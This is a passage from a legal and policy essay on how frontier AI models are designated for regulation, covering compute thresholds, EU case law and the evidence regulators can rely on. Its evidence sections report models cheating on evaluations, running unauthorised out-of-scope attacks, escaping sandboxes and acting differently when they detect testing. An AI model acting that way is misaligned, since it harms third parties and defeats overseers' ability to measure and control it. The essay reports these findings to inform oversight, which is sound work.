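| Panel alert | The panel must give reasons for its suspicion | Probably nothing until the Commission acts, because an alert binds nobody |
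| Designation | The Commission must justify its assessment under Annex XIII | The Commission's reading of the law, evidence, reasoning and procedure |
| Reassessment | The developer must give new reasons | Whether the Commission considered them, and how it reassessed the model if it did |

EU judges decide for themselves what the act means, but they review complex technical assessments only for manifest error. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. A designation that relied on one outdated benchmark could fail this test, much as it could under *Tameside* or *State Farm*.

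### Enforcement by late 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The scientific panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

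By then the Commission had apparently not designated a model or accepted a rebuttal, and no panel alert had become public. The threshold was still 10²⁵. This is not very surprising, because the leading developers' models are almost certainly above that threshold already, so the Commission can regulate them without designating them. Some rebuttals may also have stayed confidential, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not the arguments it receives.

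The first serious dispute may be about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model before release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that the act does not cover an unreleased model, however much compute it used. The Commission could answer that the duty to notify can arise before training finishes, so legislators cannot have meant to ignore models until release.

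### ByteDance and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) combined presumptions with designation before the AI Act did, and courts have examined its scheme in more detail. The DMA imposes competition duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper must meet three broad requirements, and a company is presumed to meet each one if it reaches the numerical thresholds set for it.

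| Requirement | Presumed if |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | The company has €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | The service has 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
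| An entrenched and durable position | The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three years |

In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU, and ByteDance's market value was well above €75 billion. In court, ByteDance did not dispute that it met the thresholds, but argued that the presumptions were wrong in its case and that the Commission should at least have opened a market investigation. The General Court (2024) dismissed the claim.

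ByteDance's first difficulty was the standard of proof. It argued that doubts about the presumptions should be enough to require an investigation. But the DMA requires arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, and allows companies to rebut them only "exceptionally". The court interpreted this wording as requiring a "high degree of plausibility". A company can use non-numerical evidence if it relates directly to the presumptions.

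On market impact, ByteDance argued that its value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. The court replied that money earned in China could pay for expansion in Europe, where TikTok was growing very quickly. It also found that the Commission had made a legal error by calling the low turnover irrelevant, because turnover could help to rebut the presumption alongside other evidence. But ByteDance's other evidence failed, so correcting the error would not have changed the result.

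ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because it had no family of connected services like Meta's, many of its users also used rival platforms, and Facebook and Instagram were larger. The court held that a service can be a gateway without such a family. TikTok had also reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, so it was hard to call marginal. ByteDance called TikTok a challenger to established companies. Engadget's *TikTok will still be a 'gatekeeper' under the Digital Markets Act* reports that the court agreed this was true in 2018. However, the court found that TikTok had since consolidated its position.

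ByteDance appealed. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the parts of the appeal he had been asked to examine. His opinion does not bind the judges, but they follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to Reuters' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The court had not announced a judgment by late November.

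According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling", with no easily identified weaknesses. If they meet that standard, Biondi thinks the Commission must investigate, although the DMA provides only that it "may". Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, objects that ordinary EU competition law puts the burden of proof on the authority and lets a company produce new evidence in court. He accepts that the difference comes from the DMA's design, not a mistake by Biondi. That design puts companies at a real disadvantage, but a regulator that had to prove every case from the beginning would reach far fewer of them.

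### Successful rebuttals and designations below the threshold

Microsoft's browser, Edge, met the DMA's user threshold, but after a market investigation the Commission accepted that Edge was not an important gateway. Its rival Opera sued, arguing that people with a new Windows computer have to use Edge to download another browser. The General Court rejected Opera's claim in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). Because the court ruled on the substance, a competitor can apparently have a court review a decision not to designate. A member of the public would find this much harder, because EU law normally requires a person to show that a decision addressed to somebody else affects them individually.

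The Commission has also designated a service that missed one of the thresholds. Apple's iPad operating system had eleven times the required number of business users in 2024 but slightly too few end users. The Commission designated it anyway, partly because it expected the number of end users to rise and thought existing ones were locked in.

Whether a company meets a threshold can also depend on what the regulator counts as one service. Apple argued that its App Stores for different devices were separate services. In July 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to treat them as one because they had the same purpose, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). An AI developer could face a similar dispute about whether several fine-tuned versions count as one model.

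Counting a service's users may likewise settle little until a regulator has decided what kind of service it is. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold of 45 million. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains that the contestable step was the Commission's conclusion that a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine.

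The AI Act copies some of the DMA's wording, including "exceptionally" and "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so a court would probably set a high standard for AI developers too. But the AI Act leaves out the word "manifestly" and the separate market investigation. Under the DMA, a company with a strong but incomplete case can get an investigation, during which the Commission gathers more evidence. Article 52 of the AI Act seems harsher because it requires a developer to demonstrate its whole case, possibly before its model exists.

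In *ByteDance*, the court also relied on how far TikTok exceeded the thresholds, so a developer at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would probably have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one at 10²⁶. A developer whose other evidence was weak would still lose even if the Commission wrongly dismissed one good benchmark result as irrelevant.

### Who can change the number

The power to move a threshold can sit with a regulator, a government or a legislature.

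| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Main check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by *delegated act* (a rule made under powers in the main law) | The European Parliament or the Council can block the change | Still 10²⁵ |
| Executive Order 14110 | The Secretary of Commerce | Consultation with other departments | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
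| California SB 1047 | A state agency, every year from 2027 | Approval by a new Board of Frontier Models | The governor vetoed the bill in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | The legislature | The ordinary process for passing a law | Still 10²⁶ |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by presidential decree | The act requires a test based on training compute | 10²⁶, with two further conditions |

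Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, but one supports raising the threshold and the other lowering it, much as with the aims of SB 53. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold because it refers to the most advanced models.

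Raising the compute threshold would be less risky in the EU than in California. A model that matched the most advanced models with less compute would still meet the EU's capability test, and the Commission could also designate it. Under SB 53, a model below the threshold falls outside the definition of a frontier model.

The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. If it specified which tests to use and what scores count as "high impact", a developer could check for itself whether its model qualified. The first half of Article 51 would then work much more like an objective threshold.

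The rules under Executive Order 14110 were easy to update but also easy to abolish. The order set placeholder thresholds of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace these with its own conditions and then revise them regularly. It proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

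Under SB 53, by contrast, California's Department of Technology recommends changes in yearly reviews, which start by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. This protects developers from sudden changes, but the department could recommend the same urgent correction for several years without effect.

South Korea chose an approach in between. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of the most powerful AI systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to set up a process for responding to safety incidents. The act uses cumulative training compute as the test but leaves the threshold to a decree, so the government can change it without returning to the National Assembly. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Under the decree, a system is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology available and poses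 risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

A system must meet all three Korean conditions, so the compute threshold is only a minimum requirement. In the EU, exceeding the EU's own threshold is enough unless the developer proves an exception, and a model below it may still qualify. Under the Korean test, a harmless system trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations should be exempt without its developer having to rebut a presumption, but a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ is also exempt, and no official can designate it under this test.

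### Judging one model and setting a general rule

Two US Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver show why the law treats these decisions differently. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a particular street, and the Court held that they were entitled to a hearing about their share. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a state board raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The Court held that the owners had no right to individual hearings and had to rely on the political process instead, because a rule affecting so many people could never be made if each of them had to be heard. EU law makes a similar distinction, giving people a right to be heard on individual decisions that would harm them.

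A developer facing designation can therefore expect to see the case against it and reply. If the regulator lowers a threshold instead, the developer may get only a public consultation, but it will usually have allies because its rivals face the same rule. This also makes a general power harder to use as a punishment. If Hegseth could only have changed a number, he could not have singled out Anthropic so easily, though he might still have managed it by choosing the number carefully. Similarly, if one favoured company's model used 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations and every rival's used more than 5 × 10²⁵, raising the EU threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ would exempt only the favoured company.

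To set a threshold, the Commission needs evidence about models in general, but to designate a model, it needs evidence about that model. It can't designate a model on the grounds that models of its size are usually dangerous.

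## What evidence can support a finding about a frontier model

If a regulator applying Clause B is satisfied that a model poses a serious risk to public safety, defending that finding in court requires evidence that the model can do something dangerous, that someone could get it to do so in practice or that it might do so unprompted, and that serious harm could follow. Good evidence for one of these points may do almost nothing to establish another.

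### Likelihood, certainty and date

The seriousness of a risk depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, and a regulator following *Ethyl* could weigh the two against each other.

The *standard of proof* is how sure the regulator must be to make a finding. It is separate from the size of the risk, since a regulator can be certain of a small risk or unsure about a large one. Civil courts normally use the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a power to start an investigation may need only reasonable suspicion. The word "satisfied" does not specify how sure the regulator must be.

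Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can give real help with a biological weapon and that, if it can, there is a 2% chance each year that someone will use it in an attack. The overall chance of such an attack is then 0.6% a year. Does the regulator have to prove the capability first, in which case 30% is not enough, or can it base its finding on the overall 0.6% risk?

British judges have taken both approaches. In *Re H* (1996), a council sought care orders for three girls because their older sister had accused their mother's partner of abuse. The council had to show under the Children Act that the girls were "likely" to suffer significant harm. The House of Lords held that "likely" meant only a real possibility, but that the facts used to show that possibility had to be more likely true than not. The trial judge suspected that the accusation was true but did not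 find it probable, so the council lost. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), a deportation case, the House of Lords held that the government should prove specific past acts on the balance of probabilities, but could assess the overall danger to national security from all the material together.

*Rehman* looks like the better guide for Clause B. A regulator can prove test results and incidents because they are past events, but it can only predict what a model could do for an attacker next year. If it had to be more than 50% sure of that prediction, it would miss many of the risks the clause is meant to cover. But a regulator could also base a finding of "serious risk" on many weak possibilities, so it should write down each estimate and the reason for it.

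Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By early December, two models had passed. A regulator should therefore record which version of a model it judged, with which safeguards, and when.

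### Capability measurements

A number may seem the safest evidence to put before a judge. One widely used measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026).

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

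| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Its usual method is sensible, because a model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do the work. But breaking into the marking system takes a different skill, which a regulator worried about hacking might want to count.

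If a law applied to every model with a time horizon above 50 hours, a court would have to choose a scoring method before it could say whether GPT-5.6 Sol was covered, even though the threshold appears objective. The legislature could write the method into the law, but it would then also need rules for detecting cheating and for wording the instructions. METR thinks the wording can affect how often a model cheats. The law would also need to limit the computing power a model may use during the test, because AISI has found that raising the limit changes the measured capability.

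Every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat. When testers asked the models about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI checks for cheating by reading test transcripts by hand before it publishes results. The work is slow, and the institute worries that faster releases will leave outside testers too little time to do this.

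METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator could do the same when its main measurement fails, provided that it states in its reasons which evidence it relied on.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Benchmark scores do not show whether a model would help an inexperienced person do something dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading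 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

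A developer can't use this trial to prove that AI does not help novices. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with AI giving no help or a good deal of help.

The trial by Hong and colleagues does support a narrower finding, that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It also gives good reason to doubt any regulator that infers practical help directly from benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users' skill with them keep improving. On the other hand, their participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, whereas a real attacker would. A regulator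 that cleared a model in late 2026 based on this trial alone would probably breach the *Tameside* duty of inquiry, because the trial did not test that model or a similar one.

Such trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, whereas the export restriction on Claude Fable 5 lasted about 18 days. Developers run smaller exercises instead. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes one from Anthropic in which 27 of 32 participants, across two scientific tasks, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. This is more recent but a weaker kind of evidence, because it relies on what participants think they could have done without the model.

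### Government tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute ran the model through a simulated security exercise and recorded whether it attacked software outside the exercise's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope.

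This is strong evidence that Astra behaves worse than its predecessors in this simulation. It does not show how often the public version would do the same, because the institute had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The institute said only that it was "possible" that the model would attempt this outside a simulation.

Whether the missing safeguards matter depends on what the law means by "the model". If thieves could steal the weights, or users could easily bypass the classifiers, a regulator has good reason to judge the model without the safeguards. If the law is about the product customers use, the regulator also needs evidence of how well the safeguards work. Clause B does not say which meaning applies, and a developer would raise the point.

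The developer might also point out that Astra often sought approval before an attack, and that an automated reply told it to do what it thought best. A person who got that answer might fairly claim to have been authorised. But Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A regulator could answer the objection only if it had read the transcripts and not just seen the percentage.

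The hacking test from December raises similar problems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of part of a simulated company network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats: it had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's own protections, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The institute also believes the models can probably do more than it measured. A regulator should record both kinds of caveat. A judge asking whether its conclusion was reasonable will be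 more impressed if it considered the test's weaknesses itself than if it left the developer to find them.

### Developers' findings about their own models

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

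A regulator can rely fairly heavily on a developer's own conclusions when they are bad for the developer, since it has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Having published that, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a regulator had no evidence of the capability. Reassuring conclusions need more checking because the developer wants to release the model.

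The regulator also needs to interpret the company's labels in light of the statute, because copying them into its decision could mean applying the company's test instead of the statutory one. A "low" risk of catastrophe may still be a "serious risk to public safety", because a catastrophe is so much worse than most harms. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's cyber capability describes what the model can do, not how likely it is to harm anyone.

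Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more useful than a label because it sets out an argument. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A regulator that disagrees can say which claim it rejects, and a judge can follow the dispute.

Outsiders have found problems in such reports. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had miscounted a staff survey by treating one missing answer as negative. METR also recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. These faults are modest, but nobody could have spotted the miscount from the published summary.

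The standard of proof can decide a case, as a dispute about research speed shows. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. When Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, thezvi objected that METR had just estimated a speed-up inside the company of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three. That estimate was for a different internal model, which he considers close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. If a law set the threshold at two, a regulator with this evidence could neither say with confidence that the model was below it nor show on the balance of probabilities that it was above it. The outcome would depend on which of these the law required.

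### Incidents and behaviour under test

A developer can object to almost any test on the grounds that nothing like it would happen in reality, and a regulator can answer that objection by citing incidents. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

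In a separate incident that month, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving one of its own test systems, and it later told OpenAI that models from two companies had gone beyond the scope of a test. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, and it notes that the public does not get the models in that condition.

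A regulator could use these incidents to show that unprotected models sometimes attack real targets without permission. It would need to know how many runs passed without trouble to show how often this happens. It would also need to know the cause, because fixing unclear instructions requires a different remedy from fixing a model that ignores clear ones. It should be careful about comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose, because Anthropic found its three by looking for them, and a company that never looked would have fewer to disclose.

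Regulators still need tests because they can't wait for an incident with every model, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

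The much lower figure could reflect either better behaviour or better detection of tests. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often commented that it might be under evaluation, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. In its earlier report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

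The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may attack more freely than it would attack a real company, and AISI named this kind of awareness as the main limitation of its September results on Astra. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A regulator can reduce the problem by comparing test results with records of ordinary use. It should also state whether it thinks the bias makes the model look safer or more dangerous, since both passes and failures are open to this objection.

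### Getting access to the evidence

Most of this evidence belongs to the companies a regulator would be judging. By May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without obtaining access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. AISI, which has no power over the company, had already tested the model. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had not yet decided which EU body would receive that access, and its spokesperson would not confirm whether it had formally asked for access to Mythos.

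The Commission's enforcement powers began three months later. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it may demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information. These powers should prevent a repeat of the stalemate if the model is on the EU market, but they are less certain to cover a model that a developer has shown only to selected partners or kept for its own use.

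A legal right to test a model is of little use without people who can do the testing. The Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, which supervises these models, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. They have to cover American, Chinese and European developers, and risks from cyberattacks to manipulation. AISI needed five months, an outside security company and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to build a single hacking test. The AI Office will therefore have to get much of its evidence from others, and a new tool that lets company staff report violations confidentially may be as valuable as its own tests.

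Evidence that a regulator gets from others often comes with conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see.

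Regulators can legitimately rely on a company's own data. Medicines regulators do so routinely, using inspections and penalties to deter companies from falsifying it. AI regulators have fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide, and say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

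In November 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for independent evaluators with much the same access as employees (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A legislature could also let a regulator draw an adverse conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. The developer, which holds the evidence, would then bear the consequences when it is missing. But the regulator should still need some other ground for concern, because otherwise a refusal to hand over trade secrets would be treated as proof of danger.

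### Evidence that the developer cannot see

Sometimes the regulator has evidence that it needs to keep secret from the developer. Intelligence about a hostile group is a familiar example, and the questions used to test an AI model are a newer one. If a developer sees the questions, it can train its next model on them, which makes the test worthless. A developer's trade secrets are easier to handle because the developer already knows them, so the court only has to keep them from rivals and the public.

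Courts have ruled on the use of secret evidence in cases with far higher personal stakes. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), which concerned severe restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that each suspect had to know enough of the case against him to give effective instructions to the special advocate representing him. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), which concerned a man whose assets the EU had frozen, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one sufficient reason for the decision has a solid factual basis. If the authority withholds evidence from the judges, they must decide without it. A court might require less disclosure when a company faces only a duty to commission a safety test, but a regulator that kept its whole case secret would run a considerable risk of losing.

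Secret tests are easier to check than secret informants. A judge could appoint an independent expert to repeat the test on the same model. The expert could also run it on older models whose abilities are well known, to see whether it fails harmless models or passes dangerous ones. The developer could see the method, the scoring rules and some retired questions without learning the questions still in use. These checks don't work for a report from an agent inside a terrorist group, so a regulator that has both kinds of evidence should say how far the tests alone support its finding.

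## The case for each kind of trigger

Legal scholars usually treat the choice between Clause A and Clause B as a choice between a *rule* and a *standard*. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. This differs slightly from the distinction between objective and judgement triggers. "If the model poses a serious risk" is an objective trigger, but it is still a standard. For these two clauses, the distinctions coincide, because a compute threshold is a rule and a test of whether the regulator is satisfied that a model poses a serious risk is a standard.

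In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver uses the retirement of airline pilots to show what a drafter gives up with each kind of rule. A regulator that wants to ground pilots once they become too dangerous could ban them from flying after their sixtieth birthday, ban any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish long tables combining age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors.

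Diver judges these versions by three qualities. A trigger is *transparent* if everyone understands its words the same way, *accessible* if people can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if it produces the results its drafter wanted. The birthday is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots. "Unreasonable risk" looks congruent, but only if the people applying it share the drafter's idea of what is unreasonable. The tables may be transparent and congruent, but they take a lot of effort to apply.

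An AI law could set its triggers with a table of scores on tests of biology, hacking and autonomy. Kaplow treats when lawmakers decide and how detailed the law is as separate questions. A compute threshold is crude because its drafters chose one simple measure, and they could have chosen a more elaborate one in advance.

### The argument for judgement triggers

The argument for Clause B has four premises:

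1. The risks from frontier models change faster than legislatures amend statutes.
2. No quantity that a legislature could name tracks those risks closely.
3. A regulator that examines each model will classify models better than a fixed measure would.
4. Courts can correct a regulator that misuses its judgement.

If all four are true, a law should make the duty depend on the regulator's judgement.

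The premise about speed has good historical support. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 1992 act in which the US Congress tried to settle a dispute about home taping. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, so the act made their manufacturers pay royalties, but its definition of a digital recording left out music stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the player, while accepting that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Compute thresholds become outdated in a similar way.

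But rapid change is a reason to make a law easy to update, and a regulator can update a numerical threshold. Someone who accepts that AI is changing rapidly could therefore still prefer Clause A with a yearly revision. The best reply is that a revision comes only after somebody has noticed the problem, whereas a regulator with a judgement trigger can act on the first unusual model. This advantage is real but smaller than supporters of judgement triggers tend to claim.

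If nothing measurable tracks the risk, a regulator may also struggle to judge it, because its evidence will consist largely of test scores, which are measurements too. A defender of Clause B can answer that a regulator may combine several imperfect measures, weight them differently for different models, and drop one when developers learn to game it. The Institute for Law & AI gives an example of such gaming from 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. A trigger that referred to "weapons that threaten the earth from space" would have been harder to evade, but also much harder to agree on.

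It is less obvious that a regulator would classify models better than a fixed measure would. In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the pilots' retirement age at 60, while admitting that its data did not point to any particular age. Congress later ordered a study. According to Diver, the study panel examined a wide range of medical and simulator tests and found none that predicted a pilot's loss of function well enough to replace the age limit. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts, and many later studies supported him.

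Supporters of judgement can reply that those formulas were fitted to large numbers of past cases with known outcomes, and that nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. But experts also learn from feedback, so the lack of a record limits their judgement too. A regulator probably does have an advantage with obviously unusual models, such as a small one trained only on virus genomes, but its advantage with a large general-purpose model close to the threshold is mostly assumed.

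Courts correct some kinds of misuse much better than others. A developer that a regulator wrongly restricts has the money and the motive to sue. Nobody has a comparable motive when a regulator wrongly leaves a model alone, and American courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce. Courts also correct misuse late. A US computer-crime statute prohibits access to a computer "without authorization", and prosecutors charged several people who had only broken a website's terms of service or their employer's rules. Courts read the phrase more narrowly only after those people had faced prosecution.

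The prospect of a lawsuit may still improve decisions that never reach a judge, because a regulator will take more care over its reasons if it expects to defend them. Even so, the premise about courts largely fails for missed dangers, though it holds for false alarms.

### The argument for objective thresholds

Supporters of Clause A give less weight to accuracy. They argue that the clause lets developers plan, treats like cases alike, prevents officials from picking targets, and is cheap to enforce.

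Kaplow's economic version of the planning argument is that people's behaviour is more likely to reflect a rule announced in advance than a standard whose content is settled after they act. A developer that knows it will cross 10²⁶ operations can hire security staff before training starts. But it can also plan to stop just short of the line. How much this matters depends on what the threshold measures. A developer that avoids a threshold for biological ability by making its model worse at biology has done what the legislature wanted, but one that avoids a compute threshold by training more efficiently can build the same model without the obligations.

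Bank charters suggest how unevenly officials can apply a standard. The Comptroller of the Currency, who decides which new national banks may open, has long relied on vague criteria such as a bank's earning prospects and the needs of its community. Diver reports that the approval rate rose from 45% in 1977 to 88% in 1980, mostly before the Comptroller revised his published criteria. Some of the later applicants may have been stronger, but applicants can't easily anticipate a policy change that shows up in decisions before it appears in writing.

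Thresholds also produce inequality, because they treat two models alike when the models may have nothing in common except their compute. Wikipedia's position under the Online Safety Act is a similar case. Defenders of thresholds answer that anyone can see this inequality by reading the law, and can lobby to change it. A regulator's inconsistent judgements are harder to spot because they are recorded in separate files, and an outsider may need years of data to find the pattern.

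A numerical threshold leaves officials little room to make a retaliatory designation of the kind Anthropic alleged, but they can still pick targets by choosing whom to investigate. Diver observes that courts tolerate very vague policies on prosecution. If a drafter removes discretion from the trigger, officials can regain it through selective enforcement or exemptions. However, a developer that officials single out under Clause A can still use its computing logs as a defence.

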